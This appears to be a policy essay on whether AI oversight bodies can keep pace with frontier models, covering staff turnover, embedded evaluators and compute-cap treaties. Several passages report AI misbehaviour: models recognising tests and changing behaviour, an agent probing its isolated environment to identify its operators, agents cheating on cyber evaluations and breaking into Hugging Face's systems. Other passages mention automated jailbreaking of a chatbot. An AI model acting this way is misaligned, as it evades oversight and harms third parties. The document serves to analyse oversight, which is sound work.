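An overseer needs to know how a model behaves as well as what it can do. The overseer may look for signs of deception before release, monitor the model in use, and investigate when something goes wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) examines whether these tasks will get harder. The study draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit groups and universities.

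AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that it probably will, unless developers act to prevent it. Most present methods work well on today's models, but they rely on features that future models may not have. The study identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. For instance, many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and a person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. The study rates this as the most informative signal for monitoring models, but says it is under significant pressure. Newer designs might do more of their reasoning in internal states that people cannot read, so overseers should expect written reasoning to become a weaker check. Audits before release are also getting less reliable because, according to the study, frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested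 and change their behaviour.

This kind of obsolescence is worse than the saturation of a mathematics test, because Epoch could write harder problems. If models stop reasoning in readable text, overseers would need other methods, such as examining a model's internal workings, and these are too immature to fill the gap, according to the study. AISI adds that few people routinely measure the features that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed, as the weapons designers' mistake did during the first moratorium.

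The study collects informed opinion about the future, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether designs with hidden reasoning will replace current ones. The researchers used their own judgement to rate how likely each problem is. Taylor (2026) separately gave a personal view that present oversight is "Not great, not terrible". The evidence that current checks depend on particular features of current models is much stronger than the evidence that those features will disappear by any given date.

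### Which knowledge lasts

An AI overseer's staff have roughly three kinds of knowledge, which go out of date at different speeds. General methods, such as statistics, experimental design, security practice and threat analysis, change slowly. Knowledge of how developers train models, and of how to get the best performance out of them, changes faster. Knowledge of particular tests and scores goes out of date fastest.

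METR's work provides some evidence that general methods last. When it enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026, it kept the procedure it had introduced in March 2025. The old tasks had become too easy, but timing people and fitting a curve still made sense. The logistic curve it fits was in ordinary statistical use decades before anyone built a language model. AISI has also borrowed from older fields. Its publications include statistical software for judging how uncertain a test result is, a tool for deciding when further runs of a test would add too little to be worth doing, and work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting the way security researchers report software flaws. Teachers already know the lesson OpenAI drew from SWE-bench Verified, that students do better on an exam they have seen before.

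Designing a good test also still seems to be a human skill. One task in METR's new collection asks models to design evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Overseers cannot yet delegate this work to the systems they oversee, though that finding may soon be out of date.

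Security practice goes out of date faster than its place among general methods suggests. The principle that testers should isolate a dangerous system is old and still sound, but some of the barriers used to isolate AI systems have not held up. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent that, from inside an isolated test environment and despite countermeasures, identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Later that year AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had acted against real people and organisations, and in October it reported changes to its security.

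I know of no comparable measurement for threat analysis, so its place here is only a judgement. A criminal's reasons for attacking a hospital's computers probably change slowly, but what a small group can attempt may change quickly if AI supplies skills the group lacks.

The best evidence about how long knowledge of the models lasts comes from software. AISI released Inspect, its program for running evaluations, in April 2024 and was still developing it in June 2026. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that governments, companies and academics around the world were using AISI's tools by the end of 2025. Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified with Inspect, and the program has outlasted all three tests in the table. Epoch also gives the models it tests simple tools for running commands and editing files, which it says have "persisted (with minor changes) across several generations of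 coding models".

Other habits have gone out of date. In February 2026 Epoch overhauled its SWE-bench Verified tests, including the software around the model and the limits on how much text it could process. The same key models scored significantly higher when Epoch retested them. A few months later, AISI found that raising such limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the frontier seems to move. An evaluator who still used limits that were sensible in 2024 would underestimate the newest models most, because they gain most from higher limits. Nobody has measured how quickly this kind of knowledge loses its value. At the earlier model's invented rate of 30 per cent a year, it would lose half its value in about two years, which seems a reasonable guess.

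Tests and scores stay useful for between a few months and a year and a half, and even an accurate score can lose its use. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated from many repeated runs that the models of that time could solve less than 70 per cent of FrontierMath. That may well have been correct, but within a year overseers had to judge much stronger models. Comparisons with human experts can also go out of date. On a set of biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent, and AISI says that models have since far surpassed them. The result no longer helps to rank new models, so AISI has to test practical skills, such as planning an experiment and finding out why it failed.

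These lifetimes come from a very young field. AISI was founded in 2023, so nothing it has made could have lasted ten years, and people tend to notice the tools that survived. The layers of knowledge also depend on one another. An evaluator who left in 2024 and came back in 2026 would still know why a test needs a fair comparison and enough runs, but might limit the model too tightly and then apply sound statistics to a misleading result.

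Tests are explicit knowledge, so an overseer that has fallen behind can copy someone else's. Making new ones takes a lot of expert labour. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three checking each one, to produce a set that lasted eighteen months.

### Does the technology change as fast as the scores?

Knowledge of AI may age more slowly than the scores suggest, because the underlying technology has changed much less. As far as outsiders can tell, most leading models still rely on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers first train it to predict text and then train it further on feedback about its answers. They have added a great deal since, especially the training that produced reasoning models in late 2024, but someone who understood language models in 2020 would recognise most of a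 current one. METR's measurements are consistent with this continuity. Models from 2019 to early 2025 lie close to a single exponential curve, which fit much better than the alternatives METR tried.

AI's practical abilities may also change less than tests imply. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test designers favour tidy tasks with answers that a program can check, whereas real work is messy. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research, in which the length of task that agents complete reliably grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. If he is right, an overseer's sense of what AI can do in an ordinary workplace goes out of date more slowly than their knowledge of its test results.

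Other figures from the same company suggest faster change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing certain specialised code. So even if messy work changes less than tests suggest, an evaluator who learned in March what agents could not do would have been wrong about much of it by autumn.

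The stronger objection is that an overseer mostly has to answer questions about behaviour, and knowing the architecture does not settle them. Nobody could have predicted from the transformer's design that a later version of Mythos Preview would solve a network attack that the earlier version had failed, so AISI had to run the test. New behaviour can also appear without a new architecture. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an evaluator who reads only the final score may credit a model with a skill it doesn't have. Safeguards inspectors were in a similar position after Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light.

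Continuity in the technology probably protects the middle layer of knowledge most. It explains why Inspect and a few simple tools have lasted through several generations of models, and why an experienced evaluator can adapt to a new model faster than a newcomer can. That continuity could end abruptly. If a major developer moved to a design that reasons in hidden states or keeps learning after release, much of what evaluators know about monitoring models would lose its value at once. Warhead designs stay the same because governments choose to keep them, but nobody has made that choice for the transformer, and a developer that finds something better will presumably use it.

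## Can AI oversight bodies keep people who know current systems?

AI evaluators have to keep relearning their subject, and the companies they evaluate pay people with current knowledge far more than governments do. An AI overseer could therefore lose many of its best staff every few years. The damage would depend on what their replacements already know and how much the companies let them learn.

### Staff, pay and departures

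The AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's undated *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, plus people in policy, operations and strategy, and puts its funding at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

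The New York Times put the 2026 funding of CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, at about $10 million, roughly a ninth of AISI's. If CAISI spent all of that on salaries at the top rate AISI pays its evaluators, it could employ about fifty people. The European Commission said in 2024 that it planned for its AI Office to employ more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technical specialists.

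The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Its *Careers* page explains that a technical salary combines civil-service base pay with a "technical talent allowance". Many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some describe their time at the institute as a government "tour of duty", so they probably don't expect to stay long.

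The figures from AISI's About and Careers pages, CAISI's budget and the Commission's plan don't show how long people stay or how many leave, but some departures are public. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped to create AISI, left the civil service in August 2024, less than a year after the institute's launch, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that the institute had two new directors by November 2026, so it has had three sets of directors in about three years.

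Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ilott had moved to a senior post in the department that runs the institute, so the government kept his expertise even though AISI lost a director. Leadership changes are a poor guide to turnover among evaluators, because newspapers rarely report whether evaluators leave or stay.

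CAISI has changed its leadership too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in spring 2026 that Chris Fall would be its new director.

### Two labour markets

Livermore is the only other laboratory where a physicist who leaves Los Alamos can keep designing US warheads. Much of what the physicist knows is secret and has few uses elsewhere. An evaluator at an AI oversight body can use the same skills at a developer, a non-profit or a university, so the body competes for staff with the companies it evaluates.

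The open market also helps the overseer recruit. A new weapons designer takes years to become useful, whereas the leader of AISI's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, is 25. Xander Davies studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team recently got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. People can practise much of this work at university or at home, on freely available models, before any government hires them. Los Alamos nearly stopped hiring after 1992, when its future looked bleak, but AI attracts ambitious people partly because so much is happening in the field.

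The AI Security Institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but security vetting is slower. Under its guidance, the middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs a clearance, but a new recruit from California might know current models very well and be unable to read the intelligence on who wants to misuse them.

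### A chief scientist who left after two years

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, where he started as a research director in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he is leaving AISI for family reasons. He plans to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit to research alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

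Irving was useful almost at once. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. At first he spent about 80 per cent of his advisory time on safety cases, a narrow technical subject, but by the end he spent about 80 per cent of it advising most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risks.

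Another experienced researcher from an AI company could probably have learned the first version of the job within weeks. The second version takes longer to learn, because an adviser to many teams needs to know what each has tried and which officials will act on its findings. Irving also thinks AISI now has less friction with the rest of government because its results earned it more freedom. A successor will benefit from that freedom but may not have the relationships behind it.

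The AI Security Institute limited the loss by keeping Irving as an adviser, as it did with Leung. He can still draw on his memory of past decisions, but how well he keeps up with current work will depend on what he does next. In his farewell, Irving invited experienced researchers to "come and do my job", so the institute had probably not yet settled on a successor. In October 2026 its job board still had an open call for people interested in becoming a research director.

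The simple model of competence, which uses invented numbers, shows why turnover can do little harm to one kind of knowledge and ruin another. The competence of the overseer with good access settles at 0.92 if staff stay for five years on average, and at 0.88 if they stay for only two, so that half leave each year. The drop is small because recruits bring most of the knowledge that leavers take with them.

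The same formula gives a very different result for institutional memory, such as why an earlier test misled everyone or which of a developer's assurances turned out to be wrong. New recruits have none of it, so r is 0. Suppose staff add 0.2 a year by learning, and only 5 per cent of institutional memory fades or goes out of date each year. It then settles at 0.80 if people stay for five years and at 0.36 if they stay for two.

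A two-year tour of duty suits an institute whose main job is to test the newest model before release. It suits a regulator much less, because a regulator must judge whether a company has kept its promises over several years. Good files can preserve some of what departing staff know, although the experience of the weapons laboratories suggests that they will not preserve all of it.

### Secondments, pay and early access

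A secondment, or temporary posting to another organisation, lets evaluators learn a skill by working beside people who have it and then take it back to their own. Some people work at AISI on secondment, and Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 Britain and the United States committed their institutes to "exchanging talent". Such exchanges spread good testing methods, but neither institute trains frontier models, so they cannot teach each other how developers do it.

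To keep people who know current systems, an overseer would have to send its staff to work at the developers regularly. If knowledge of particular models loses half its value in about two years, an overseer might want each evaluator to spend six months at a developer every two and a half years. A fifth of its evaluators would then be away at any time, and some would presumably take jobs with the developers hosting them. Developers could also second their own staff to the overseer, but secondees who expect to return to a company may be reluctant to criticise it.

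Special pay rules let a government pay people with scarce skills more than its ordinary salaries. AISI's talent allowance, for example, has clearly helped, since the institute has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But doubling the £145,000 ceiling would still leave it far below a package worth millions, so pay mostly makes public service affordable for people who already want to do it. Conflict-of-interest rules can cost them much more than the salary. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion. The NRC had not checked whether its own incentives worked, and AISI could avoid that mistake by recording who turns down its offers and why people leave.

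Early access lets staff study each new model before its public release. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Independent evaluators get similar access. For tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and the unedited reasoning the model writes before it answers. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

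Accounts differ on how much overseers learn from early access. In its publicity, the AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to AI companies' "development approaches", but the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the top models. Perhaps companies describe their methods in general terms and withhold the details.

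Testing a finished model also reveals little about what happened during its development. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo does external testing and so has an interest in wider access, but tests of a finished model cannot show how well a company monitors the models it uses internally.

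### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

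Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. It acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there was no settled way to pay for them.

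In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access, with METR the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, make narrower checks and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

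OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can remove certain categories of information |
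| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, and later the monitoring of models | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
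| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The terms vary a good deal. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, and that their access will not be comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's description of its own access makes that hard to dispute, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot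 with broader access in early 2027.

Embedding evaluators in an AI company is a good way to pass on tacit knowledge, because they work alongside the people training the newest model. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with alignment colleagues. Some of what the team learns would take an outsider months to work out from tests.

Getting that knowledge back to the evaluator's own organisation is difficult. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams and barring people embedded at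 one company from working at another at the same time. These restrictions are understandable, but they mean that the six embedded evaluators may hold nearly everything METR learns inside Anthropic. If two of them leave, METR colleagues outside the team cannot fill the gap, because they have not seen the work and are not allowed to open its files.

Six people is also a very small team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right if the aim is to audit the whole company. A small team can still do useful work on a narrow question, such as whether one training run taught a model to deceive.

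### Supervisors who stay with one company

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority with a legal right to information. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The teams read regular reports from their bank, question its staff, and look more closely when something seems wrong. The NRC similarly has resident inspectors with offices at nuclear power plants.

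Continuous supervision would suit AI well. A team that followed one developer all year would learn about each model during training, instead of starting again at every release. Its members would also remember what the company said about the last model, so the team would have the institutional memory that short postings lack. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the total number of supervisors could be fairly small. Twenty for each of six companies would be 120 people. At AISI's top rate, their salaries would total about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of the institute's annual funding. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them, because 120 people is more than AISI's whole staff in May 2026.

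The main danger is regulatory capture, in which supervisors come to serve the interests of the company they supervise. Some may hope for a job there, and others may simply adopt its outlook after years of daily contact. Outsiders can't easily notice this, because supervisors use discretion and keep much of what they see confidential. Bank and nuclear supervisors have ways to reduce the risk, but these also reduce expertise. Moving people to a different company at least every five years gives each company fresh supervisors who know less about it. Making supervisors wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised would lose even more expertise in AI. If people lost 30 per cent of their knowledge of particular systems each year, an invented rate, someone who stopped working on models for three years would return with about a third of it. People who foresaw that might not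 take the job.

Supervisors who focus on single companies can also miss problems that several companies share. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that supervisors had watched each bank and neglected the risks that arose between banks. Supervisors responded by examining the same issue at many banks at once. An AI supervisor could do this too if its teams were allowed to share information.

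### AI systems as reviewers

Overseers already use software to do work that would take people far too long. When a chatbot refused to tell AISI's testers how to make anthrax, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. US financial regulators use programs to search reports of every securities trade for signs of manipulation, because there are too many for people to read. Embedded evaluators face a similar volume of material. Transluce will have six weeks to review a large number of transcripts from OpenAI's training and testing runs, and it has built a tool, Docent, for analysing how AI agents behave.

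AI reviewers could ease the shortage of experts, and they should improve as models do. But automated monitoring works best on records that have a consistent form, such as trades, and may miss misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. A reviewing model might also share blind spots with the model it reviews, especially if the same company trained both.

Staff who read only an AI system's summaries would also get less practice at reading the evidence themselves. Weapons designers had a similar problem during the first test moratorium, when they came to trust their computer programs too much. An overseer can guard against this by having people check a random sample of transcripts without seeing the AI's verdict.

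### Dependence on the companies

The main objection to these measures is that most of them work only if the companies cooperate. A developer that controls access can decide which systems evaluators learn about and influence what they tell others. As late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published, two people told Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

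Evaluators can also become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic before it became its evaluator, and Anthropic will pay for its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A company that can buy its evaluator has more influence over it than one that can only hire away its staff.

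The dependence also affects people inside the companies. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators learn much less from people who are worried about the legal consequences of what they say.

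Defenders of embedding reply that evaluators without access would know even less. The terms of access have also improved. METR and Apollo can explain publicly how redactions limit their conclusions, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Overseers can also keep learning without the companies' help. Irving arrived at AISI thinking that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, a view he now calls "a bad take". When AISI began studying how to control untrustworthy models, no developer had defences for it to examine, so one team simulated defences while another attacked them. Irving still thinks that some research, including work that needs full access to the inner workings of frontier models, goes most smoothly inside a company.

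These replies justify embedding evaluators, but not letting the companies set the terms. Some dependence is unavoidable, since even the NRC relies on applicants for much of its information about their reactors. But the NRC can refuse a licence when the information is inadequate, whereas AISI has no regulatory power and a non-profit can only withdraw and complain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's aim as closing the gap between what it understands about its systems and what evaluators understand. As long as access is voluntary, a company can reopen that gap by ending a pilot, and most of what the evaluators had learned about its models would be out of date within a few years. A legal right of access would prevent that, but it would not reduce the difference in pay.

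## What would keep changing if frontier AI development were halted?

Even with a legal right of access, AI overseers would have to keep learning at whatever pace the companies set. A halt to AI development could ease that burden, because companies would stop building new models for overseers to learn about. How much it would help depends on what it stops, and people use words like "halt" and "pause" for at least three different policies.

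A cap on training computation bans training any model with more than a set number of operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. A cap with research limits also bans research into methods that would make models more capable or cheaper to train. A release pause only keeps new models from the public while developers continue to build them.

| | Cap on training computation | Cap with research limits | Release pause |
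|---|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Stops above the cap | Stops above the cap, and overseers restrict some training below it | Continues |
| Algorithmic progress | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Mostly stops, if governments can enforce the limits | Continues |
| Chip production | Continues | Continues under inspection, but work on better chips stops | Continues |
| Better use of existing models | Continues | Partly continues | Continues, and developers also learn to use models the public has not seen |
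| Spread of copied models | Continues | Continues | Continues for models already released |

A release pause would probably be the worst of these for overseers. An institute that studies public models would have no new ones to study, while the developers' unreleased models kept improving. Only people with access inside the companies, such as embedded evaluators, would see the gap growing.

### A treaty that would stop research as well

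*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft treaty that borrowed principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, perhaps for decades. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that fears such AI would lead to human extinction.

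Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They set the cap low partly to allow for better methods. Developers could train with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they first handed over their code and data, and if inspectors from both the United States and China approved each run in writing at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of models that existed when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

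Most of the monitoring concerns chips. Governments would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it at a declared site. Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Inspectors would also have to work out whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running does, so inspectors could allow only running by requiring slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power use, or repeat a job the operator had declared and compare the results. If they still could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

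Other staff would watch methods and people. Training runs in the monitored range could use only techniques on an approved list, so somebody would have to read the code and recognise any technique not on the list. A research division would decide which projects came too close to general AI. It would interview people who used to do such work, track where they were employed, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to follow individually. They estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and following all of them would be much harder.

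Chip inspectors' knowledge could stay useful for a long time, especially since the treaty would ban research into more efficient AI chips. Those who read training code or judge research projects would need to understand methods almost as well as the people they check. They would have few places to learn, much like nuclear weapons designers since 1992. The draft's monitored training runs would be one, since Scher and colleagues expect them to keep the treaty's technical staff "(somewhat) up to date" on progress that happens despite the ban.

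Much would keep changing even under this treaty. Factories could go on making AI chips, although the coalition could limit yearly output to prevent any country from stockpiling them, leaving the treaty and quickly training something dangerous. Published models would also remain in use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of these have published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall them. Anyone with 16 H100s could legally train such a model further for a week, roughly the time needed for 10^22 operations, without telling anyone.

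It is less clear whether people could keep finding better ways to use old models. The draft's definition of training methods leaves out prompting (writing instructions for a model), but the commentary says the research limits would need to cover algorithms that models use when they run. The limits might or might not cover software that lets a model work for longer or that divides a job among several copies.

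The use of existing models matters more now than when Scher and colleagues wrote. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, which made it easier to let people run them. OpenAI now estimates that its agents can do many research tasks of a few hours on their own. Scher and colleagues had warned that once such models existed, overseers would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them. They also think it is much harder to check that an existing model is not doing forbidden research than that nobody is training a new one.

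### How fast methods improve

A cap without research limits still lets researchers get more from each computing operation. Estimates of this improvement range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by about two thirds each year, a threefold gain in efficiency. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

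In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a factor of about 6 a year, with wide uncertainty. Single tests become too easy too soon to record long-term progress, so they built a statistical model that puts the difficulty of tests and the ability of AI models on one scale. This lets them compare two AI models that never took the same test. They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

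The highest figures are for catching up with an ability that some model already has. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined index of tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less computation than any before them, to estimate how fast the computation needed was falling. The median line shows a fall by a factor of 16 a year, and an average across scores, weighted by the author's judgement, gives about 60. The author forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

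The estimates of 3 and 60 differ partly because they count different things. MIRI's includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, which improved a great deal after 2023. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower knows that the goal can be reached, can use published methods, and may be able to train a small model on a larger one's answers.

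Some of the measured gain may not be real. Commenting on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong, one reader found gains of 16 to 26 times a year reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, as a measure of how fast the cost of reaching a test score falls. But the reader thought, for several reasons, that they overestimated catch-up progress itself. Newer models are more likely to have seen test questions in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, and a model that remembers answers will seem to have learned more from less computation.

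Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that all such estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change a result by almost a factor of ten. If so, even the difference between 3 and 16 might be due more to the method than to AI itself.

The catch-up rate seems more relevant to a halt, because overseers would mainly fear that somebody could cheaply reproduce an ability known to be dangerous. But the high figures come from a period when leading companies kept producing stronger models for others to imitate. A halt would end that supply, and developers would presumably use up the easy gains from copying.

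### A cap that has to fall

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations to train on the day a halt begins. If efficiency improves g times a year, then after t years it takes

10^27 / g^t

If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, it drops by a factor of 243 in five years, to about 4 × 10^24. If it falls by a factor of 1.5 each year, it drops by a factor of only 7.6, to about 1.3 × 10^26. The last column gives the time until a run within the cap could produce the capability, if governments set the cap at 10^26, a tenth of the initial requirement, and leave it there.

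| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after five years | Time until a cap of 10^26 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^20 | 10 months |

The highest rates can't last for five years. At 16 times a year, one H100 could by then produce in eleven days a capability that now needs an enormous data centre. At 60 times a year, it would take about twenty minutes. Both results are hard to believe. High rates would still be a problem in the first year or two, when a fixed cap could fail before governments had agreed how to revise it.

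Lower computing requirements also make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the chip speeds they assume, a run of 10^27 operations would take 100,000 H100s almost four months. If the computation needed for the same capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, then after five years 1,000 chips could do the job in seven weeks. If it fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, 10,000 chips would still need about five months, and satellites or electricity records might well reveal them.

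So the cap has to fall, and overseers need to know how fast. If they lowered it by a factor of 1.5 each year while efficiency improved by a factor of 3, their tenfold margin would be gone in a little over three years, and after five years the cap would be 32 times too high. If they lowered it by a factor of 3 while efficiency improved by only 1.5, after five years it would be 32 times lower than necessary and would ban a lot of harmless training. Developers and governments that wanted to train larger models would then have good reason to complain.

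Steady progress would give some warning, but Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at once. A single published paper describing a similar jump could use up most of a tenfold margin.

Overseers could measure how fast training methods were improving by training a model with the same number of operations every year, using the best methods they knew, and testing what it could do. They would need people who are good at training models, whereas today's government institutes mostly test models that others have trained. The measurement would miss any method that its inventors kept secret.

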